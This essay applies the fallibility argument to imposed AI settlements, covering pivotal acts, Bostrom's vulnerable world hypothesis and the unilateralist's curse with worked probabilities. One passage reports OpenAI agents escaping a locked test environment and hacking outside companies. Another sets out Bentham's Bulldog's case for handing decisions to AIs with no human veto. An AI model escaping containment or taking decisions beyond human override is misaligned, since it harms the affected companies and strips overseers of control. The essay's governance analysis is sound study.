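# Fallibility of those who would impose an AI settlement, as an argument for inclusive decisions

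## What an imposed AI settlement is, and why fallibility matters

The fallibility argument is an objection to letting a small group decide for everyone how the world builds, limits or uses advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents hold that any such group may be mistaken, and that procedures which give many people real influence would produce better results. Political philosophy has older arguments of a similar kind, since some defences of democracy rest on the reliability of majorities and some defences of free speech rest on the fallibility of censors. The argument entered AI policy through a series of proposals to slow, license or ban the most capable systems, nearly all of which would impose rules on people who never agreed to them.

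An *imposed settlement* is a lasting arrangement for advanced AI that a few actors put in place without the agreement of most of those it binds. An *imposer* is a person, company, state or coalition able and willing to bring one about. An *inclusive procedure* is a way of deciding in which many of those affected, or their representatives, have real influence on the result. The distinction depends on who decides, so the same worldwide ban could be an imposed settlement or the result of an inclusive procedure.

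These definitions describe two extremes, and most real proposals fall somewhere between them. Where a proposal falls depends mainly on how much the people making the decision overlap with the people bound by it.

### Real proposals on the scale

A pivotal act is an extreme case of an imposed settlement. One group uses advanced AI to take a single large action meant to end the danger from all other AI projects, and nobody outside the group has a say.

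A company that restrains only itself imposes very little. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later ones, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Agreements among companies reach further. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Very few parties decided on the accord, but it lacks the binding force of a settlement.

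Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to supply that force. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for American legislation on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
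- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
- The law would moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The government could block commercial releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, but Stanton notes that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secretive. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that one form of the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Amodei rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

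This outline falls at different points on the scale for different people. As law, it could be fairly inclusive for a voter in Ohio but close to an imposition for someone in Chengdu. One executive wrote it, but elected legislators would have to pass it, so Americans would have real influence through their representatives. Most people affected by advanced AI will live elsewhere and have no vote for those legislators. Amodei also pairs the domestic rules with export controls to keep chips from China, and nobody expects Chinese citizens to help decide on those.

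The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is harder to classify, because its signatories, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, did not propose a settlement. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. It remains open who would then decide to use them, and they could serve a treaty among a hundred states or a private agreement between two.

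The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is nearest the inclusive end, at least in part. The full text, in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

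Both conditions, however, apply to lifting the ban, and the signatories set none for enacting it. A handful of powerful governments could impose the ban without consulting anyone and still comply with the statement. The organisers have some evidence that the public would consent. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that their own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. A campaign's poll on its own wording is weak evidence of what people would accept once they had heard the drawbacks, though it is better evidence that few people like the status quo.

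### Three things an imposer can get wrong

People who impose an AI settlement can misjudge how dangerous AI is. Those with influence over policy disagree widely about this. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said of fears that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic." In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees warn of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. A settlement based on either view would go badly if the other were correct. A ban on a fairly safe technology would prevent possible medical and economic gains, and light rules for a very dangerous one could do far more harm.

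Estimates of the danger from AI change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had been a leading proponent of acceleration, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After the breach, he said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. If Altman had been able to set permanent rules that spring, they would probably have differed from the ones he would have set after the breach.

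An imposer can also be right about the danger but pursue the wrong goal. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its designers gave it a norm against doing so. Suppose that shopping without the assistant has become impractical. If eating meat is permissible, the designers have taken an ordinary freedom from many people for no good reason. If it is seriously wrong, a settlement that left shoppers free to buy meat would be the mistake. Such errors are hard to detect because no accident or security breach would show which one had occurred.

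An imposed settlement can also have harmful side effects. Sacks called Amodei's outline "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but startups cannot. As VandeHei and Allen report his reasoning, the requirements are fixed costs that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb, but that would be too much for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. If he is right, even a law with a sound aim and view of the danger would concentrate the industry in a few companies. Amodei addressed his principles to frontier models, which weakens the objection, though much would depend on how Congress defined "frontier". Exempting small models has a drawback too, because safety advocates worry about systems that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* conceded the general point in a comment published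 with the statement, saying that pacing has to be international and well done, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

A good settlement requires the right answer on danger, on aims and on side effects. If an imposer has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each, and a mistake on one doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, the chance of getting all three right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, and the same calculation applies to a parliament.

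### Results, and wrongs that do not depend on results

The fallibility argument is instrumental, meaning that it favours inclusive decisions because of the results they produce. Many critics of imposition also believe that it wrongs people whatever its results, because it subjects them to a power they never accepted. This objection to domination would still apply in full to an imposer who was certain to choose well, even though the instrumental objection would not. An argument based on results can also favour imposition. If a small group proved more reliable than any broad procedure, and no slower, a person who cared only about results would have to side with the small group.

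Critics sometimes combine claims about legitimacy with claims about reliability. Replying to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked who should set the pace and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, which seem to be questions about legitimacy. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Those facts bear on reliability, because commercial interest can bias judgement, and a biased imposer makes errors in a predictable direction. Amodei partly agrees, writing that no one should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, although his stated reason is that a single defector could put the public at risk.

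### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the fallibility argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who imposes a lasting settlement for advanced AI may be wrong about the danger, the aims or the side effects.
2. A wrong settlement would do great and lasting harm.
3. An inclusive procedure would be more likely than the imposers to choose well.
4. The extra time an inclusive procedure takes would not add enough risk of catastrophe to cancel that advantage.
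5. Therefore an inclusive procedure offers the better expected result.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but the possibility that a few people might be wrong is not a sufficient reason to stop them from deciding for everyone, because legislatures, referendums and citizen panels might be wrong too. Similarly, the fact that surgeons make mistakes is not by itself a reason to let other patients vote on an operation. Steingrüber and Baum apply the same reasoning to those who would choose an AI system's values democratically, who they say must show that their own method does not run the risk of bias they find in the experts' method.

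Without a settlement, the leading companies still impose an arrangement on others, even if none of them intended a lasting one. They continue to decide what to build and when to release it, and the consequences fall on people who had no part in those decisions.

The case for inclusion depends on two claims, that broad procedures choose better than those who would impose a settlement and that the world can safely wait for them. Recent events give some reason to doubt the second. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Congress had passed no new law and the models had kept growing more powerful.

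### The basic comparison

The trade-off between reliability and delay depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the imposers choose well, *q* the chance that the broad procedure chooses well if it finishes, and *d* the chance that catastrophe comes while the broad procedure is still deliberating. A good settlement counts as 1, and a bad settlement or a catastrophe counts as 0.

Imposers who act at once have an expected score of *p*. The broad procedure scores only if no catastrophe interrupts it, which has probability 1 − *d*, and if it then chooses well. Its expected score is (1 − *d*)*q*, so inclusion wins when

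(1 − *d*)*q* > *p*, which is the same as *d* < 1 − *p*/*q*.

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, the risk during deliberation must stay below 1 − 0.875, or 0.125. The delay this allows depends on the annual risk of catastrophe. At 5 per cent per year, the broad procedure loses its advantage after a little over two and a half years, and at 1 per cent, after about thirteen. If *q* is no higher than *p*, no delay is worthwhile.

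The formula leaves out some important considerations. For example, it treats a bad settlement as being as bad as a catastrophe. If a bad settlement is instead worth 0.5, perhaps because people could later repair it, imposing scores 0.85 and the broad procedure scores 0.9 if nothing interrupts it. The broad procedure is then better only if *d* is below about 0.056, so the case for waiting is weaker when people can live with the mistakes. If a bad settlement is worse than the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent (a permanent tyranny, say) and scores −1, the broad procedure is better as long as *d* is below one third.

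The formula also assumes that imposing a settlement is quick and safe, but the attempt might itself set off a catastrophe, such as a war between states that refuse to submit. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.63 in the original example, and the tolerable *d* rises from 0.125 to about 0.21. The value of *d* can also change. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the option to buy time, and a temporary slowdown that worked would lower *d* while a broader procedure was under way.

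Nobody can observe these three numbers directly, because there aren't many past AI settlements to count, so the evidence has to come from related subjects. Theorems about voting and research on diverse groups bear on the gap between *p* and *q*. The history of state planning and the forecasting record of AI experts bear on *p*, surveys and citizen panels bear on *q*, and estimates of how soon dangerous systems will arrive bear on *d*.

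## The case for acting without broad agreement

Most people who defend an imposed settlement accept that a small group can be wrong. They argue that seeking broad agreement is worse, usually because they think *d*, the chance of catastrophe during broad deliberation, is very high. Some add that imposers could leave the hardest questions to others. A newer argument, from 2026, is that humans in general are such poor moral judges that they should let AI make important decisions.

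### Stopping the careless developer

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for acting alone. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about any subject at least as well as people can. He pointed out that people usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. An AI is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its makers intended. If a very capable AI was not aligned, he argued, people could not try again, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but he expected many problems to appear only once a system was already dangerous.

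Developers also face a deadline. Suitable chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so ever smaller groups will be able to build a lethal system. Yudkowsky guessed that five other groups would have the capability within two years of the first. If the largest developers all agreed to hold back, they would only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. One careful company building a weak, harmless system would not help much either, he argued, because that system would not stop a careless competitor from catching up six months later.

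He concluded that while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. He did not think an AI could be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone and still be strong enough to stop every other project. He recommended no particular act, and expected all the known candidates to remain politically unacceptable.

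On these assumptions, even a very unreliable imposer can be better than waiting. If there is a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe during deliberation, and the broad procedure would choose well 90 per cent of the time, the procedure's expected score is 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045. An imposer with a 5 per cent chance of success would do slightly better, at 0.05. Yudkowsky's standard was similarly low. He would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the estimate of *d*, so his record as a forecaster matters a lot.

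### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), reaches a related conclusion from a more general starting point. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of material very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and sooner or later hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

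Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, or solve global problems that involve vital security interests. People's motives vary widely, many are selfish, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

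He describes four ways in which a technology could do this, each with a nickname:

- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction, and a few of them use it.
- **Safe first strike:** a handful of powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something devastating.
- **Worse global warming:** a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful action, and the combined effect is ruinous.
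- **Surprising strangelets:** a technology has a hidden danger, and people with good intentions go ahead because they have misjudged it. The name comes from a hypothetical accident in a physics experiment.

Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could be a case of the safe first strike problem. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

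He considers four remedies and finds two weak. Halting all technological progress would be a catastrophe in its own right. Changing people's motives would not achieve much against easy nukes, because he thinks halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The other two are extremely effective policing, which in some cases would require constant surveillance of everyone, and a global authority that could compel states to cooperate. Surveillance alone would do little about a race between states, since a government that watches its citizens perfectly still has the same reasons to compete with other governments.

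Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such powers once a black ball was in sight. The superpowers accepted for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiators have to explain why an arrangement is needed, answer objections, agree on details and set up institutions. He adds that a world authority need not arise by consent. For the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency.

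Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, but doesn't say whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a harmful ideology might capture a world government that then never allowed anyone to try an alternative. The policing he has in mind would suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so someone who wanted to impose a disputed view of the good life would need a different argument.

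The surprising strangelets case is a problem for anyone who hopes that a central authority would keep the world safe. Bostrom gives the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A world authority would not protect against such a mistake if its own experts made it.

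### Ending the danger first and settling values later

Many people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) objected that the original definition covers only actions that will still make a large positive difference a billion years later. A commenter replied that a delay could qualify if someone also had a plan for using the extra time to reach a good long-term outcome.

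*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022), by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, responds to people who asked whether a small subset of humanity should have so much control. Soares agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since none existed, he thought the job of preventing extinction would fall to whoever happened to be in a position to do it. He argued that this group should end the immediate danger and then leave the question of how to shape the future to some wider process that allows for moral growth. He compared fixing a society's present values for ever to the Romans permanently imposing theirs.

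Under the two-stage plan, the imposers still have to judge the danger correctly and avoid harmful side effects, but they no longer have to decide what everyone should ultimately want. At the earlier figure of 90 per cent for each judgement, this raises their chance of getting everything right from about 73 per cent to 81 per cent. However, they must then give up their power, and the later process must choose well. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance, the whole plan succeeds only about 52 per cent of the time, which is worse than imposing everything at once. The plan looks much better to someone who doubts that any small group has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the right aims. If that chance is 50 per cent, imposing everything at once succeeds only about 40 per cent of the time.

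Imposers could not completely leave values out of the first stage. Someone has to decide when the danger is over and who takes part in the process that follows, including whether anyone represents animals or future people. Soares expected that many reasonable procedures would produce much the same result, so it should not matter who did the job. If he is wrong, the imposers will influence the result simply by designing the process.

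In the comments on Soares's post, Rob Bensinger and Haydn Belfield disagreed about whether an international agreement could come in time. Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, thought that most hopes for governance required something like fifty years of experience with human-level AI before anyone could destroy the world, and that there might be only five years or one. Belfield called fifty years "a bit pessimistic". He pointed out that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and states signed it in 1972, and that the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. He concluded that two states could reach a verifiable agreement in under five years.

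Belfield's examples show that governments can move quickly once they want an agreement, but not how long they take to want one. By his own account, strategists had largely developed the ideas behind the 1972 nuclear agreement by about 1960. A delay that long matters even at modest levels of risk. With the earlier values of 0.7 for *p* and 0.8 for *q*, five years of negotiation are worthwhile only if the annual risk of catastrophe is below about 2.6 per cent, and twelve years only if it is below about 1.1 per cent.

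### Passing decisions to AIs that reflect on morality

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Soares treat human error as a drawback of imposing an AI settlement. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses it as a reason to take most decisions away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, which published it as a personal guest post.

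Nearly every past society did things that people now regard as atrocious, such as oppressing people for their race or sex and torturing prisoners, so there is reason to doubt that ours is the first to avoid serious moral error. Future mistakes could also be much larger. Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future conscious beings to be digital, and fears that humans would ignore their suffering much as they now ignore that of wild animals. AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and quicker than people, and would then make fewer such errors.

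Under the proposal, the handover should happen only after people have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, good at philosophy, consistent in their preferences and willing to change their values for good reasons. The AIs should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. If there are objective moral truths, the AIs should follow them. Otherwise they should seek a compromise among the views that people would hold after careful reflection. For instance, a moral theory that half of humanity would end up holding would get half the weight in decisions.

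Everyone's considered values would therefore count, but people would not have the final say. Bentham's Bulldog rejects a human veto, arguing that a chess champion would not play better if a beginner could block moves. The reply to the objection that this disenfranchises humans is that giving digital minds political rights would be a liberal way to bring about the handover, and that excluding them would disenfranchise far more beings. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe.

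It is hard to see how people would agree to this handover. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that people would ignore AIs' moral advice when it was strange or demanding, and argues that this is a reason not to leave humans in charge. But people who would ignore the advice seem unlikely to vote for a system that makes it binding. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept that future generations will run things according to different values. They have no choice about that, though, whereas they could refuse the handover. If most people did refuse, its supporters would have to give it up or impose it.

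### Critch's reply and the answers to it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, accepts much of what Yudkowsky assumes. He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets them, and that no weak action would prevent it. He denies that the first group to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. A company would probably develop other startling capabilities before AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. Critch even thinks that humanity should have some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to build that shutdown capability.

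Recent events partly support this reply. Sam Altman's turn towards pacing after the OpenAI breach suggests that evidence of danger can change a powerful sceptic's mind, but it had not led Congress to pass a law by late November.

Critch also thinks that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he wrote that if a laboratory planned to disable its competitors by force, the competitors would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake. They would rush to beat it, taking less care over safety. The laboratory would also have to recruit people willing to break property laws and violate borders for the greater good. Its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of them would steal the AI and use it against the company.

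Critch instead proposed a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each carry out part of a large change. His example was a worldwide system for detecting rogue AI and shutting down the equipment it runs on. It would be a pivotal act for one institution to impose this system, but several governments and companies could separately design, build and install parts of it, so that no single group would have to frighten everyone else. Critch argued that this was safer and more practical than one institution acting alone, but did not predict that it would succeed.

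Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the system sounded less frightening only because Critch had left out the details. He asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. If ten governments forced such a system on the rest of the world, they would still be imposing a settlement, but a mistake by one of them would do less damage than a mistake by someone acting alone.

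Another answer came up in a parallel discussion, under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. A critic there had said that people mostly do not make complex systems safe through heroic interventions. A defender of pivotal acts, apparently Bensinger, replied that this is only a general rule and cannot be used to recognize an exception. If humanity really were in the exceptional situation, people who relied on the rule would die. The critic replied that an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by seizing the control room, but that most of the safety of nuclear plants comes from the many other layers of protection engineers build into them.

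The defender is right that the rule gives no way to identify its exceptions, but a group that sets it aside must identify them itself, which is difficult if they are rare. Suppose that one alarming situation in a hundred requires drastic action by a single group, and that a group recognises 90 per cent of these cases but wrongly sees an emergency in 10 per cent of the others. In a thousand situations it would act correctly 9 times and mistakenly 99 times, so only one in twelve of its actions would be right. Someone who believes that missing a real case would mean extinction might accept those odds, but a mistaken attack on other companies or states could start a war.

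### How reliable the imposers must be

In Yudkowsky's argument, the people who impose a settlement can be wrong about many things, but they must be right about whether they can trust their own AI. If they trust it when they shouldn't, they cause the catastrophe they meant to prevent. He thought alignment was so difficult that in 2022 he saw nobody on course to achieve it in time. His argument therefore explains why someone would need to act, but it gives no existing group a good reason to think it should.

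The rulers of a superpower that enforced the kind of scheme Bostrom describes would have to recognise a real emergency and then, for as long as the scheme lasted, refrain from using their new powers for anything else.

Soares's argument depends on the people who impose a settlement giving up power when the danger is over. He offers some evidence that they would: he says that all the serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to avoid deciding the future themselves. But those researchers had no such power when he wrote, and the people who eventually control the most capable AI may be executives or government officials with other commitments.

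Bentham's Bulldog sees deciding which AIs are ready as the crucial judgement, and suggests testing them with philosophy benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether they are better than the best humans. Philosophers disagree about many of the questions the AIs would have to settle, so they might well disagree about which AI had answered them correctly. Another suggested safeguard is to require several companies' models to agree before anything happens, which would work only if the models did not all share the same mistakes.

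Critch's approach requires officials who can understand a demonstration of danger and will act on it before a less careful developer catches up. It does not require whoever imposes a settlement to be unusually trustworthy.

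## Why the most mistaken actor is the likeliest to act

Having several possible imposers is dangerous even if each is fairly reliable. If five companies could each impose a settlement alone, the world would get one as soon as any of them judged it a good idea, and that company would probably be the one that overrated it most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done but which took only one who thought it harmless. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

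### How the risk grows with the number of actors

Bostrom and colleagues imagine several actors, each able to carry out an initiative alone. All of them want only the common good, and the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. Each actor's estimate of that value has a random error and is as likely to be too high as too low. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is positive.

Let *e* be the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one. If one actor's mistake does not make another's more likely, the chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is

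1 − (1 − *e*)^N.

Suppose that each actor independently has a 0.1 probability of mistaking a harmful AI settlement for a good one. With five actors, the chance that at least one imposes it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With ten, it is about 65 per cent. The risk is this high even though none of the actors is careless or selfish. If the five decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is only about 0.9 per cent.

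Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the overestimate is likely to be larger when there are more bidders. The average estimate of a large group tends to be close to the truth, which is the idea behind the Condorcet jury theorem. But when anyone can act alone, whoever has the highest estimate decides.

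Real actors also have biases, which make matters worse. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, points out that people tend to favour their own ideas. Those who judge badly or tolerate more risk will act alone more often and will probably carry out the plan less well.

### Why vetoes have the opposite problem

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block an initiative. If five actors must all agree to a good settlement, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of wrongly rejecting it, at least one will block it about 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite treaties that every signatory must ratify and the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

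A group can also require any number of approvals between these extremes. The results below are for five actors who each make either kind of mistake 10 per cent of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful settlement goes ahead | Chance that a good settlement fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

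The number of approvals a group should require depends on how often bad proposals come up and how much harm they do. The economists Sah and Stiglitz proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) that a simple majority is best when members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, and proposals would do as much good as harm on average. If bad proposals are more common or more harmful than that, the group should require more approvals.

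With the error rates in the table, requiring four approvals is better than requiring three only if the expected harm from bad proposals is more than 9 times the expected benefit from good ones. Unanimity is best only if the expected harm is more than 729 times the expected benefit, and letting anyone act alone is best only if the expected benefit is more than 729 times the expected harm.

A defender of pivotal acts might think the imbalance is that large. But if only one alarming situation in a hundred is a true emergency, as in the earlier example, and the two mistakes are about equally bad because either could mean extinction, the expected harm is 99 times the expected benefit. The best of the five rules is then to require four approvals.

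### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, anyone who could act for the common good alone, or single-handedly block others from acting, should become less willing to do either, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and reasons before acting. In an example from the essay on digital minds, ten organisations each misjudge a hard case 10 per cent of the time. If criticism from inside and outside cut that to 3 per cent, the chance that none of them made the harmful mistake would rise from about 35 to 74 per cent. However, discussion takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information is dangerous to share. People also often disagree even after hearing all the same facts.

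Actors who cannot talk to each other can still allow for the curse. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else acts, presumably because everyone else has judged the initiative harmful. Each actor should therefore estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that all the others think it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires when the true values of initiatives vary about as much as the errors in judging them. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the initiative looks better than neutral by about half a standard deviation of those errors, or by a full standard deviation with four actors.

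*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that if everyone stayed silent because of this reasoning, their silence would be no evidence of what they thought, and each would again have reason to trust their own judgement. One stable solution is for those who favour the initiative to act only some of the time. In the five-actor example, if good and harmful settlements are equally likely and mistakes about them equally costly, each supporter should act about half the time. A harmful settlement would then go ahead about 23 per cent of the time rather than 41 per cent, but a good one would fail to go ahead about 5 per cent of the time. A majority vote would make both errors far less often.

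Actors can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, cuts the chance of a harmful settlement from 41 per cent to 10. Existing laws or a vote among those able to act would be easier to accept, and where no vote is possible, each actor can try to predict the result. In 1974 many American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for continuing.

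It is unclear how well people manage this without a formal rule. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. In one game, which Baldava describes in *Unilateralist*, a prize is in one of two boxes, and each player gets a private hint of varying reliability. The group opens box A unless at least one player insists on box B. Lewis and colleagues found that people usually imposed their choice too often. They did so less often when only a few people could impose a choice and those people knew the stakes were high, because nobody wanted sole responsibility for a bad result.

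This exception could well apply to the heads of a few AI companies or governments. But an executive who believed a competitor was about to destroy the world might feel more responsible for doing nothing.

### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle does not clearly fit history, since much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so another reason to defer would only slow progress.

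Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The examples are also weak evidence about the curse itself, because it assumes that everyone shares a goal, and Tubman did not share the slaveholders' goals.

Society has often found other ways to limit the damage from independent action. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories.

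### Applying the curse to AI

Perhaps only a few actors could impose a settlement. If only two governments could force the world to stop building advanced AI, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it should, the chance of a mistaken halt would be 19 per cent. If only one could, there would be no curse, and the chance would be 10 per cent.

A single developer can also release a dangerous system alone, and probably more actors can do that than can impose a worldwide halt. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging such a system safe, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent. The curse is therefore a stronger objection to reckless building than to an imposed halt. It can even support a kind of imposition, because if one regulator with the same error rate decided for all ten developers, the risk of a harmful release would fall from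 65 per cent to 10.

Developers also have motives that the model leaves out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that deploying a possibly misaligned system can be rational for one actor even when it is very bad for society. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AGI race and finds that developers who fear catastrophe and trust their own safety work more than their rivals' have the strongest incentive to race. It calls this the unilateralist's curse, but the cause is rivalry. Each developer cares who reaches AGI first, whereas Bostrom and colleagues assume that it makes no difference who acts first.

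A voluntary slowdown has the veto problem. Axios reported that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. If a slowdown works only when all five leading developers join, any one of them can block it, and a good slowdown would fail 41 per cent of the time even if all five judged it honestly. The developers also have financial reasons to refuse, since Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. Anyone who uses the curse to criticise an imposed halt should therefore also want a way to overrule a single developer that refuses to slow down.

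These calculations assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and face similar commercial pressures. Suppose that a shared mistake misleads all five developers 5 per cent of the time, and that separate mistakes bring each one's total error rate back up to 10 per cent. The curse becomes weaker because their mistakes now tend to coincide, and the chance that at least one imposes a harmful settlement falls from 41 per cent to about 28 per cent. But voting becomes a much less effective remedy, because the chance that a majority supports a harmful settlement rises from 0.9 per cent to about 5 per cent.

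### How many people need to take part

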